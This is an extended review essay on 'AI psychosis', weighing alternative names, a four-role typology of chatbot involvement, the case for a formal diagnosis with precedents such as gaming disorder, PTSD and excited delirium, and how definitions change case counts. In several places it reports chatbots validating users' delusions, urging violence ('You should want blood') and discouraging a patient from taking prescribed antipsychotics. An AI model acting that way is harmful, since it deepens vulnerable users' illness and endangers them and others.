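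They tested this by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a user while another played the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia, and each pair discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, no human took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The experiment shows that the loop can occur once a chatbot is reinforcing paranoia, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots start doing so.

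Au Yeung and co-authors' 2025 paper proposed the name "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation", where LLM stands for large language model. This name is broader than "AI psychosis", since a person can become unstable without losing touch with reality, and it identifies the model as the cause more explicitly. The paper tested models with simulated users rather than patients. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that the simulated users expressed increasingly delusional ideas, and that the chatbots were especially prone to reinforce ideas the users only hinted at. Such a test can show a model encouraging a delusion but not a person acquiring one, so it does not fully support the word "induced". The review found seven articles on AI psychosis, and this was the only one that was not purely conceptual.

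Nielsen and Osler's term, "existential drift", contains no medical word. "Drift" suggests a gradual change in how someone relates to the world, without a single moment when they break from reality. This fits stories that begin with a screenplay or a gardening project and end weeks later in a hospital. But the term could also describe someone gradually becoming religious or falling in love, so a doctor would still have to decide which cases need treatment.

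| Name | What it asserts | Where it puts the fault |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis" | Someone has lost touch with reality, and AI is involved | The model, by implication |
| "AI delusional disorder" (MacCabe) | The person has delusions without the other features of psychosis | Mostly the user, who has the disorder |
| "Technological folie à deux" (Dohnány and colleagues) | User and chatbot strengthen the same false belief in each other | The exchange |
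| "AI-associated psychosis" | Psychotic symptoms and chatbot use occur together | Nowhere |
| "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" (Au Yeung and co-authors) | A model has disturbed the user's state of mind | The model |
| "Existential drift" (Nielsen and Osler) | The person's relation to the world has gradually changed | The exchange, if anywhere |

"AI-associated psychosis" is the safest name for research because it makes no claim about cause, but that caution is easy to lose when the name is shortened. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) begins with "artificial intelligence-induced or -associated psychosis" and then shortens it to "AI psychosis" for the rest of the paper. The shorter name doesn't separate cases that AI caused from those that merely coincided with its use, a distinction the longer name was meant to keep.

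None of the alternatives has replaced the popular label. Dohnány and colleagues list "AI psychosis" among their own paper's keywords, presumably because people search for that term.

### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author, object

Another response was to stop looking for one better name and divide up the cases. John Torous, who directs the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, did this with Matthew Flathers, a software engineer, and Spencer Roux, who has lived experience of schizophrenia. Their paper, *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026), distinguishes four roles that a chatbot can play:

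- A catalyst sets off new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy. A father with no psychiatric history asked a chatbot about the number pi. After more than 300 hours of conversation, he believed in mathematical formulas that could alter reality.
- An amplifier makes existing symptoms worse. An Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis deteriorated as a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs.
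- A co-author helps develop a harmful story that the user may act on. In 2021, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after his AI companion encouraged the plan.
- An object is what the delusion is about. A Florida man became attached to a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet and believed that OpenAI had taken her away. Police shot him dead in the crisis that followed.

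These cases have little in common apart from a chatbot, and the Windsor break-in happened the year before ChatGPT came out. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous explains why the chatbot's role matters for treatment. If someone developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers, the chatbot is the object of the delusion, and taking it away will probably not stop the illness. But if a patient was managing an existing illness well until a chatbot romance began keeping them awake all night, the chatbot is an amplifier, and helping them stop using it and sleep again might help a lot.

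The roles overlap more than the examples suggest. Aarhus University describes the Florida man as already severely mentally ill, which would make ChatGPT an amplifier as well as an object. ChatGPT was arguably a co-author too, because it replied "You should want blood" when he wrote about attacking OpenAI's executives, according to chat logs that Futurism quotes. The typology combines two questions, whether the person was ill beforehand and what part the chatbot played in the beliefs and plans. Recording an answer to each would be clearer than choosing one role per patient.

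Torous regards the catalyst as the truest form of "AI psychosis" and thinks it is very rare. He would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is AI psychosis. That question is better, but it is hard to answer for any individual. Schizophrenia and related illnesses often begin in adolescence or early adulthood. People of that age also use generative AI the most, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review that adopts the four roles. Some of them will have a first episode while using a chatbot heavily and would have had it anyway. Heavy use can also be an early sign of the illness, since people who are becoming unwell often sleep less and withdraw from their friends.

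### A diagnosis becomes a joke

People began applying the label to others who were not ill almost as soon as it became popular. In summer 2025 Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, said he had approached the edge of what is known in quantum physics by doing "vibe physics" with chatbots. Some people suggested this was an AI-inspired delusion. Waite thought that unlikely, since Kalanick also described himself as a "super amateur" physics enthusiast, which is not how people with grandiose delusions usually talk. Kalanick probably made the much more ordinary mistake of overrating a conversation with a flattering chatbot.

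By 2026 people were using "AI psychosis" as a joke about themselves and their industry. On 30 April Lehrer went to the "AI Psychosis Summit" hoping to learn about the subject, and found an obscene deepfake video of two famous men playing at the door. Lehrer then organised a more serious discussion, the "AI Psychosis Salon". Close to a hundred people asked to come and about twenty did, including psychiatrists who treat patients for it, journalists, technologists and "self-professed sufferers".

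Lehrer describes people using the term for the frantic mood of the AI boom and for the sense that fake images have made reality unreliable. It can also mean depending on AI so much that one's reading and reasoning get worse. Haslam called this kind of spread to different and milder problems concept creep, and here it took about a year. Lehrer thinks people find the change less frightening once they have a crude name for it. Joking about "AI psychosis" may also make it easier to admit to overuse, though someone who is really losing touch with reality might hear friends laugh about having it and conclude that it is nothing to worry about.

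The people who call themselves sufferers of "AI psychosis" may be the start of the looping effect that Hacking described, since they have applied the label to themselves. It is not known whether the label has changed how they behave. Some may have been in hospital, while others may mean only that they used a chatbot too much, and the label does not distinguish between them.

News coverage led Torous to expect a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" in his clinic, but it never came. He complains that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis", which makes it harder to notice the people for whom AI-induced psychosis may be real. Lehrer thinks the most acute cases look reasonably preventable, but suggests that the looser meanings of the term may point to something more sinister and need their own labels.

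## Should it be a diagnosis? The argument and its precedents

Torous would rather ask what part a chatbot played in an illness than whether the illness is "AI psychosis". Other researchers ask whether at least some of these cases belong in the official manuals, the DSM and the ICD, neither of which lists any form of AI psychosis. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) also use the ICD for health statistics and payment systems.

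Nielsen and Osler argued against a new category in May 2026, mostly on conceptual grounds. Au Yeung and colleagues set out the arguments on both sides that August without settling the question. Practitioners seem uneasy about the popular name but worried about the problem. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) reports on 97 submissions from members of a professional society. About 62% of those who answered chose "misleading, but concerning", 20% found the phenomenon simply concerning, and fewer than 9% thought it overblown. The survey had no question about whether AI psychosis should be a diagnostic category, although the summary of the results concludes that most experts reject it as one. Someone could find the popular name misleading and still want a diagnosis under a better one.

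Psychiatrists have made most of these arguments before about other conditions, and we know how some of the older disputes turned out.

### Gaming disorder and the case for research

The most practical argument for a diagnosis is that it would help doctors notice cases and let researchers count the same thing. Au Yeung and colleagues think that, with a diagnosis, clinicians would routinely ask psychotic patients about chatbots and regulators could log the harm as they log the side effects of medicines. They compare it with gaming disorder, whose listing they say raised awareness of problem gaming.

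One precursor of gaming disorder was a satire. In 1995 the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg made up "Internet Addiction Disorder", with symptoms that included "voluntary or involuntary typing movements of the fingers", according to *How Have Researchers Acknowledged and Controlled for Academic Work Activity*, a review of studies of medical students. Serious research began the same year, so the field would probably have existed without Goldberg's satire. *Merging Theoretical Models and Therapy Approaches* traces that research to Kimberly Young's 600 case studies of people who had lost control of their internet use and had trouble with money, relationships or work as a result.

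The DSM's editors moved cautiously. A working group reviewed more than 250 articles, according to *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* (Darvesh, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2020). In 2013, the DSM-5 listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition that needed further study. It had nine draft criteria, such as deceiving other people about gaming, and a person had to meet five within a year. Researchers could use these criteria even though no one had declared the disorder real.

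WHO went further when its member states adopted gaming disorder in May 2019 as part of the ICD-11, after a four-year consultation that Humphreys, Higuchi and colleagues (2019) describe in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*. To be diagnosed, a patient must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and carried on despite the harm, normally for at least 12 months, so playing a great deal is not enough on its own.

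The results so far are modest. Long, Bhad and colleagues (2022), in *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder*, collected reports from six countries. They are addiction specialists who support the listing, so they had no reason to play down its effects. China's health authorities published an expert consensus in 2019 and treatment guidelines in 2020, and Italy planned to screen for people at risk. But Australia had no national strategy, the United States had no national treatment guideline, and reliable training for doctors was scarce everywhere. China had also restricted children's gaming time before the listing, and the Swiss government had treated excessive gaming as a concern since 2012. (The ICD-11 only came into effect in January 2022, so this was an early look.)

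The listing also prompted more research, as its supporters had hoped. *Moral panic and gaming disorder* mentions later studies that linked the disorder to insomnia and anxiety, among other problems. But the additional research has not settled whether the diagnosis is valid. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore whose researchers concluded that problem gaming was better understood as a consequence of other conditions, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In another study, 60.4% of the people diagnosed had a different diagnosis a year later, though many of them had mild cases at first.

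Musetti and colleagues also report a complaint that WHO carried the criteria over from gambling disorder without clear justification. In support of the diagnosis, brain studies have found similarities between people with gaming disorder and people with other addictions. A 2025 analysis of four surveys of German teenagers, *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, describes the symptoms as a matter of degree. That makes it harder to argue that the disorder has the "zone of rarity" that Kendell and Jablensky required of a condition known only by its symptoms.

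The industry objected too, with the Entertainment Software Association insisting that research "prove[s] video games are not addictive" and urging WHO to reverse its decision. Game companies had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the academic critics who called the listing premature had a reasonable case.

For AI-associated psychosis, the useful precedent is the DSM-5's provisional listing, which gave researchers shared criteria six years before WHO recognised a disorder. An agreed case definition could do the same here without a diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest writing this definition by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The panel would include AI researchers and people who have experienced such psychosis.

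Doctors don't need a new diagnosis to ask patients about chatbots, and asking seems worthwhile whether or not the manuals add one. Au Yeung and colleagues propose taking a "technological history", just as psychiatrists already ask about drugs. It would cover which systems the patient uses and for how long, whether they talk to a chatbot through the night, whether they have named it or think it is conscious, and what happens when they stop.

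### What veterans gained from a diagnosis

Au Yeung and colleagues also hope that recognition would validate patients' experiences and lead doctors and insurers to treat the problem as legitimate. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is the best precedent for this.

The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, included "gross stress reaction", a short-term response to extreme events such as combat. The second edition dropped it in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. Veterans who then came home with nightmares and sudden rages had no fitting diagnosis, and doctors often attributed their symptoms to their character or upbringing. From 1970, members of Vietnam Veterans Against the War met in discussion groups in New York, joined by the psychiatrists Chaim Shatan and Robert Jay Lifton. In 1972 Shatan described a "post-Vietnam syndrome" in the *New York Times*.

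The psychiatrists preparing the DSM-III did not at first plan to include a disorder of this kind. Veterans and their allies gathered case histories and lobbied the psychiatrists to add one. They also worked with clinicians who treated survivors of other catastrophes, including concentration camps and severe burns. The manual listed the condition in 1980 under a name that did not refer to Vietnam or war.

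The new diagnosis attributed a veteran's symptoms to what had happened to him rather than to something wrong with him. It also gave him a recognised basis for claiming disability compensation. But Congress had authorised a network of counselling centres for Vietnam veterans in 1979, a year before the DSM-III appeared. Pressure from veterans helped bring about both the centres and the diagnosis, so the help veterans received was not all due to the diagnosis.

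PTSD has been a useful diagnosis, but its validity is still disputed. The anthropologist Allan Young argued in the 1990s that clinicians and researchers had built it out of their own practices rather than discovered a timeless condition, though he did not doubt that the patients were suffering. Even with official criteria, researchers disagreed about how many people had PTSD. A large study in the 1980s estimated that 31% of the men who served in Vietnam had had it at some point. In 2006, researchers reanalyzed the data and lowered the estimate to 19% after checking combat exposure against military records and requiring real impairment.

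The comparison breaks down because the veterans lacked a suitable diagnosis, whereas someone who becomes psychotic while using a chatbot can get one today. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe Ms. A, who was admitted to a psychiatric hospital in an agitated state, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors gave her antipsychotics, her delusions cleared, and she went home with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note to rule out bipolar disorder.

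Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the publicised cases would fit another existing diagnosis, acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions come on suddenly and clear up within weeks or even days. This is only a hypothesis, and it is not easy to reconcile with Au Yeung and colleagues' account of a gradual decline that begins with everyday use. But a gradual decline can end in sudden psychosis, and doctors have other diagnoses for patients who do not recover so quickly.

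So an official listing would add least for the people who are most ill. People with milder problems, such as an intense attachment to a chatbot, would gain a diagnosis they can't get now. Nielsen and Osler worry that doctors would wrongly treat these same people as sick. They point out that affection is a predictable response to a product designed to win it, and that nobody diagnoses a cinema audience for mourning a film character.

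The campaigners would also be different. The veterans knew that something was wrong, but a person in the middle of a delusion usually does not want a diagnosis, so relatives and people who have recovered would have to campaign instead. Etienne Brisson, from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative's crisis, and it brings together people who have been through something similar. The group provides some of the validation that a diagnosis might, without anyone having to agree on criteria.

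### Names that hardened too early

"Excited delirium" shows how much damage a premature name can do. In 1985 the Miami pathologist Charles Wetli and the psychiatrist David Fishbain described seven recreational cocaine users who became delirious and agitated and then suddenly died, five of them in police custody. The title of their paper began with "Cocaine-induced psychosis". Medical examiners later used "excited delirium" to explain the deaths of people whom police had restrained, including some who had not taken cocaine. The American College of Emergency Physicians endorsed the term in a 2009 white paper.

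This was the reification that Kendell and Jablensky described. An examiner could conclude that a man had excited delirium because he struggled violently and died, and then give excited delirium as the reason he died. The diagnosis attributed the death to the man's own condition and drew attention away from what the officers had done to him. Wetli had been badly wrong before. In the 1980s he suggested that a series of Black women found dead in Miami had died from a combination of cocaine and sex. A later review concluded that they had been murdered.

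The American Medical Association rejected excited delirium as a diagnosis in 2021. In 2023, 38 years after the paper on seven deaths, the National Association of Medical Examiners stopped endorsing the diagnosis and the emergency physicians withdrew their white paper. That same year, California barred coroners from recording excited delirium as a cause of death and police officers from using the term in their reports.

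Like excited delirium, "AI psychosis" began with a few striking cases that drew attention because they ended badly, and its name includes a supposed cause. These similarities are a good reason not to put it in a diagnostic manual on the present evidence. But the resemblance is limited, because no medical body has endorsed "AI psychosis" the way emergency physicians endorsed excited delirium, and psychiatrists began objecting to the name within months. Psychiatrists can also interview living patients and read transcripts of their conversations, while an examiner dealing with a death in custody often had to rely on the officers' account.

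Childhood bipolar disorder went wrong in a different way, because it extended a diagnosis that was already well established in adults. Adults with the condition have distinct episodes of mania, but in the mid-1990s Joseph Biederman and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital argued that mania in children often looked like severe, persistent irritability. Other doctors and many parents took up the idea. Between 1994–95 and 2002–03, the rate of doctor's office visits by young Americans with a bipolar diagnosis rose about fortyfold.

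Some of these children probably had bipolar disorder that earlier doctors would have missed. But Ellen Leibenluft's group at the US National Institute of Mental Health followed children who were constantly irritable without distinct episodes, and found that they tended to develop depression and anxiety later, not bipolar disorder. Many children with the bipolar diagnosis had been taking antipsychotics, which can cause severe weight gain. In 2013 the DSM-5 added a new category, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, partly to give constantly irritable children a different label.

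The surge came from doctors applying an existing diagnosis more loosely, so careful wording in a manual is not enough to prevent another. A diagnosis with "AI" in its name would be especially easy to apply too loosely, since so many patients now use chatbots. It could also stop doctors from looking for other causes. Ms. A's doctors noted that they still had to rule out bipolar disorder. If "AI psychosis" had been available as a complete explanation, a busy hospital might not have investigated further.

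Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on the DSM-IV, advised psychiatrists in an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025) to ask patients about chatbot use and consider whether it could have contributed to their symptoms. But he opposed a new edition of the DSM, because expanding the list of diagnoses had led to overdiagnosis and taken scarce resources from the severely ill. His position is sensible, since a doctor can record a chatbot's part in an illness without giving the illness a new name.

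### The same machine or the same illness?

Nielsen and Osler's more basic objection is that "AI psychosis" may group patients by the wrong feature. They rely on a distinction that the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers drew between the form of an experience and its content. Remembering, imagining and hallucinating a white mouse are experiences with the same content, the mouse, but different forms.

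The content of a delusion is often a poor guide to diagnosis. A man who is sure that his neighbours are spying on him might have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, each of which needs different treatment. Doctors would not diagnose him with "neighbour psychosis", because that would put different conditions under one label. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI could do the same.

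Sorting the delusions by form does not produce a new category either, according to Nielsen and Osler. The reported delusions are mostly about a spiritual mission, a conscious or godlike AI, or a romance with an AI. Grandiose and romantic delusions long predate AI and occur in many disorders.

Au Yeung and colleagues reply that the reported cases look different from established psychotic disorders in several ways. The table gives part of their comparison.

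| Feature | In established psychotic disorders | In reported chatbot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations (clinical) | Perception-like experiences without an outside stimulus | Rare, and sometimes closer to reading a "voice" into text on a screen |
| Disorganised thinking | Speech that jumps between loosely connected ideas or makes no sense | Not prominent, though some users write long, rambling texts with the chatbot |
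| Outside control | Thoughts or actions feel as if someone else has imposed them | Users willingly hand decisions over to the chatbot |
| Withdrawal | Less interest in company of any kind | Less contact with people, but intense contact with the chatbot |

The last two rows are the most interesting. Patients with schizophrenia often describe outside control as an intrusion, which is quite unlike asking a chatbot what to do and gladly obeying. But Au Yeung and colleagues based this comparison on press stories, case reports and partly their own clinical judgement. They say that it is not a set of diagnostic criteria and that nobody knows how common these patterns are. Some of the patterns, such as losing sleep because of screen use, also occur in people who are not psychotic.

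Pointing to a shared cause would be a better reply to Nielsen and Osler. Doctors group very different symptoms together when they know the symptoms share a cause, as they did with syphilis, which can affect the skin, the heart or the mind. If chatbots cause or worsen some psychotic illnesses, it makes sense to study those patients together even if their delusions aren't about AI.

Researchers who want to do this have to separate the cause of a patient's psychosis from the content of the delusions. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, uses "AI psychosis" only for patients whose chatbot use made their psychosis worse. It puts patients who have delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use in a separate group.

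### From the air loom to the chatbot

Machines have appeared in delusions for more than two centuries. In 1810 John Haslam, the apothecary at London's Bethlem Hospital, published an account of James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1885 the psychiatrist Victor Kandinsky described a patient who believed that "currentors" were tormenting him by using a machine to put disturbing images into his head. By 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk had seen other such patients and written a paper about the "influencing machine" they described.

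*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) follows the history up to the present. In Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after people acquired radio and television. Delusions about technology also increased in American hospital records over the twentieth century. At one US treatment programme, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions between 2016 and 2024 had delusions about technology, and the odds of having such delusions rose by about 15% a year. Patients thought that someone had hacked their phones or that social media posts contained messages for them.

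Several researchers have also met patients who had delusions about the internet but had never used it. Hearing of a technology seems to be enough to make people afraid of it. So we should expect more delusions about AI now that AI is famous, even if chatbots were harmless. Nielsen and Osler borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" from an earlier debate about internet delusions. It seems right as an account of what the delusions are about.

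As a general theory, this is too convenient. Bokhari and colleagues admit that their version risks being circular, because any delusion about a new technology seems to confirm it. They suggest that researchers predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, but nobody has done this. They also cite two psychiatrists, Hirjak and Fuchs, who think modern technology suits psychosis unusually well because it works by hidden means and across great distances, and makes mental processes seem like objects that someone could tamper with.

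The main reply is that a chatbot responds to the user's particular belief, at any hour, and often agrees with it. Matthews's air loom existed only in his mind, and a radio does not change its programme for a listener who thinks it is speaking to him. Hudon and Stip use this reciprocal dialogue to distinguish chatbots from the technologies in older delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues say that delusions about technology are old, but that having a machine help to build the delusion is arguably new.

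Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that AI hallucination contributes alongside sycophancy, since the model may invent details that the user takes as evidence. Hudon and Stip compare the result to cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis in reverse. A therapist gently helps a patient examine the evidence for a belief and test it, while a sycophantic chatbot supplies reasons to keep it. Technology can also help patients test their delusions. In a 2005 case that Bokhari and colleagues describe, a patient and clinician used the internet to test the patient's delusion about the internet, and the results went against it.

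I find it hard to dismiss chatbots' interactivity as nothing new, but it is evidence of a possible new route into psychosis, not of a new kind of psychosis. People also answer back, which is how one person comes to share another's delusion in *folie à deux*. Neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 still lists *folie à deux* as a separate diagnosis. It would be odd for the manuals to drop the human version and then add one for chatbots, unless the chatbot cases turned out to need different treatment.

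### What "induced" claims

Some researchers prefer "AI-induced psychosis", which at least specifies the AI's supposed role. Nielsen and Osler object that it makes the cause sound far too simple. They compare it to "job loss psychosis", a name nobody would accept, although losing a job can help bring on an illness in a vulnerable person. Hudon and Stip similarly treat chatbots as a new source of stress that acts on existing vulnerabilities.

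In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) defend "induced" as a description of the experience, not a claim about its cause. But they also say they prefer the term for its "greater etiological precision", which contradicts that defence because etiology is the study of causes. Most readers will take "induced" to mean "caused".

Their own list of what the reported cases might be makes the word look worse:

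- a psychotic illness that would have happened anyway, with AI as the subject of the delusions
- psychosis that AI-related stress set off in a vulnerable person
- strongly held ideas that a chatbot reinforced but that fall short of psychosis
- a mood disorder, such as mania, with psychotic beliefs about AI

Only the second is clearly an induced psychosis. Tong and colleagues accept that the existing reports cannot reliably tell the four apart.

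Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, we might expect far more cases, given how many people use chatbots. This counts against a strong and common effect, but not against a rare one. A drug that triggered psychosis in one user in 100,000 would still be causing it, and doctors would want to know about that risk.

Some psychiatric diagnoses do include a cause. PTSD requires a traumatic event, and the DSM also lists psychosis induced by drugs or medication. Nielsen and Osler note that predisposition matters in both. But this also supports the case for a diagnosis, because it shows that a diagnosis can name a cause without claiming that the cause is sufficient.

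For a diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, the DSM requires that the symptoms begin during or soon after intoxication or withdrawal, and that the substance be one that can produce them. Doctors know from long experience that amphetamines can cause psychosis, but nobody has comparable evidence for chatbots. Even with such evidence, the cause can be hard to judge in a particular patient. A 2020 meta-analysis found that about a quarter of people diagnosed with substance-induced psychosis were later diagnosed with schizophrenia.

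To look for the missing evidence, Hudon and Stip suggest following people over time, recording how many hours they spend with chatbots and how often they use them at night, and testing whether heavier use predicts more symptoms, especially in people with known risk factors. The order of events would be important because people who are already becoming ill may turn to chatbots more. Until someone does such a study, "AI-associated" is the better term.

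### A definition that lets in too much

Nielsen and Osler can most easily criticise the 2025 definition by Au Yeung and a different group of co-authors, under which worsening anxiety could count as "AI psychosis". In the same paper, Au Yeung and those co-authors called "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" a more precise term, so they seem to have known that "psychosis" did not quite fit.

The definition is easy to repair, so its flaws don't rule out every possible diagnosis. In Lehrer's interview, a psychiatrist gives the ordinary clinical rule that a patient must have at least one of four symptoms: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised behaviour or disorganised speech. The 2026 paper by Au Yeung and colleagues has already narrowed the term in this way.

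But the narrower definition leaves out people whom chatbots may also harm. Au Yeung and colleagues mention someone with an eating disorder whose chatbot confirms their distorted view of their body, and someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who can now ask a chatbot for reassurance all night. Neither is psychotic. If "AI psychosis" became the official name for what chatbots do to mental health, doctors and regulators might overlook these patients.

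A broad category would make more sense for monitoring, and a narrow one for research on psychosis. Drug monitoring already works this way. Under the UK's Yellow Card scheme, doctors and patients can report any suspected side effect without first showing that it belongs to a recognised syndrome. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the scheme to cover harm from AI. A doctor might report only that a patient talked to a chatbot for 12 hours a day, stopped sleeping and became suicidal, and investigators could decide later what to call it.

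### Stigma, looping and pressure on companies

Nielsen and Osler fear that a diagnosis would lead users with strong attachments to chatbots to hide those attachments, even from their families and doctors, so that nobody would notice if they started to become ill. Au Yeung and colleagues also object that the name ties severe mental illness to something bad about AI. Østergaard and Nielbo raised the same objection to "hallucination".

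Recognition could also reduce shame, as it did for some veterans, by placing part of the blame outside the patient. This would be more likely if people knew that psychosis responds to treatment, a point that Spencer Roux, one of Torous's co-authors, stressed to the Harvard Gazette. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger for "AI psychosis". I suspect it depends on whether people hear the name from a doctor or in a joke.

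An official listing could also speed up the looping effect that Hacking described. Multiple personality, his main example, got its own entry in the DSM-III in 1980, and diagnoses multiplied over the following decade, though not only because of the manual. With published criteria for AI psychosis, doctors would know what to look for and patients would know what to report. Chatbots would learn the criteria too, since developers train models on text from the internet. If a worried user asked whether they had AI psychosis, a sycophantic chatbot might agree with whatever they suspected.

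As Au Yeung and colleagues say, looping is not a reason to rule out a diagnosis. But it is a reason to collect careful descriptions of cases soon, before patients and doctors have all read the same list of symptoms. Otherwise researchers may mistake a close match between new cases and the criteria for evidence that the criteria were right.

Despite their objections, Nielsen and Osler concede that "AI psychosis" may be worth keeping as a political term, because companies are releasing persuasive chatbots with little regulation and an alarming name makes people ask who is responsible. They write that "evocative terminology may be one of the few tools available" for holding powerful companies to account. But they are not very confident in it. OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after a public outcry, then made it friendlier again when users complained, which suggests to them that a company can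 ignore even a name like this one.

Au Yeung and colleagues are more hopeful, and credit public discussion of AI psychosis with encouraging new safeguards and research funding. But this happened while "AI psychosis" was only a popular label, so it supports discussing the problem, not listing it in a diagnostic manual. A listing might even reduce the pressure on AI companies. "Excited delirium" helped police departments by attributing deaths to a condition of the person who died, and an AI company could similarly use a formal diagnosis to describe the harm as an illness that a few vulnerable customers already had.

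## Counting cases: how the definition changes the number

Researchers have begun counting cases of "AI psychosis", though it is not a formal diagnosis. One count was 28 patients in more than three years at a large American medical centre, and another was more than half a million ChatGPT users in a single week. Both could be accurate, because they measure different things.

### Patients who fit one definition and not another

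Ms. A, the woman who believed ChatGPT would let her talk to her dead brother, was 26 and had never been psychotic. *You're Not Crazy* therefore presents her illness as new-onset psychosis. But she was taking a prescription stimulant, had first turned to the chatbot after a "36-hour sleep deficit", and described a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking". Her chat logs are mixed evidence too, because ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was not possible, then told her that she was "at the edge of something".

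She became psychotic again three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept little while travelling. ChatGPT had moved to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that the second episode supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, though it doesn't settle what caused the first. Her episodes count as two cases if the definition includes any psychosis that begins or worsens alongside chatbot use, but probably as only one if the chatbot must have reinforced the delusion.

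*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who had taken about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept for about five hours over six nights. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed.

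The doctors diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features. The patient called it "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot "speculative", but the hospital still wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. A researcher counting cases by diagnosis would miss this man, but might include him after reading the care plan.

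Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, classify a similar case differently, as "artificial intelligence psychosis co-occurring with substance-induced psychosis", implying that the patient had two conditions. The two patients may have differed in ways that justify the different names, but the name determines whether a drug-related case also counts as an AI case.

Heavy chatbot use can also begin after the illness does. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. Over the next weeks he improved little, and went from spending a few hours on games and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI.

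In a case like this, the chatbot use might be just a symptom. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's psychiatrists, describes a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. Nobody thinks the showers cause the mania.

Collections of press stories are larger but have the same problem. An early review by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues identified 17 possible cases of AI psychosis in the media. A later one, which *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises, covered 36 cases but also included emotional dependency, self-harm and suicide, so the increase doesn't show that psychosis became twice as common.

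### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee published a systematic count of patients in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They started from the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at the center between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

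An early version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the method. The team searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded records that were not really about AI, and patients whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. This left 73 patients. Three raters then read the notes and sorted the patients into groups:

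- 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that the raters linked their psychosis to their use of a chatbot.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes did not record any use of conversational AI.
- 17 had used a chatbot, but the raters judged the interactions neutral.

The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases of AI psychosis as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. It was an amplifier in 18 cases (64%) and an object in six (21%). In the other four it was a catalyst or co-author, so a chatbot set off new symptoms in at most four patients.

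The same 73 patients can therefore produce very different numbers of cases:

| What counts as a case | Patients | Share of all 215,712 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, with AI mentioned in the notes | 73 | 0.034% |
| A delusion about AI, or psychosis linked to chatbot use | 56 | 0.026% |
| Psychosis and any recorded chatbot use | 45 | 0.021% |
| Psychosis linked to recorded chatbot use (the study's definition) | 28 | 0.013% |
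| The same, in a first episode of psychosis | 17 | 0.008% |
| A chatbot set off new symptoms | 4 at most | 0.002% at most |

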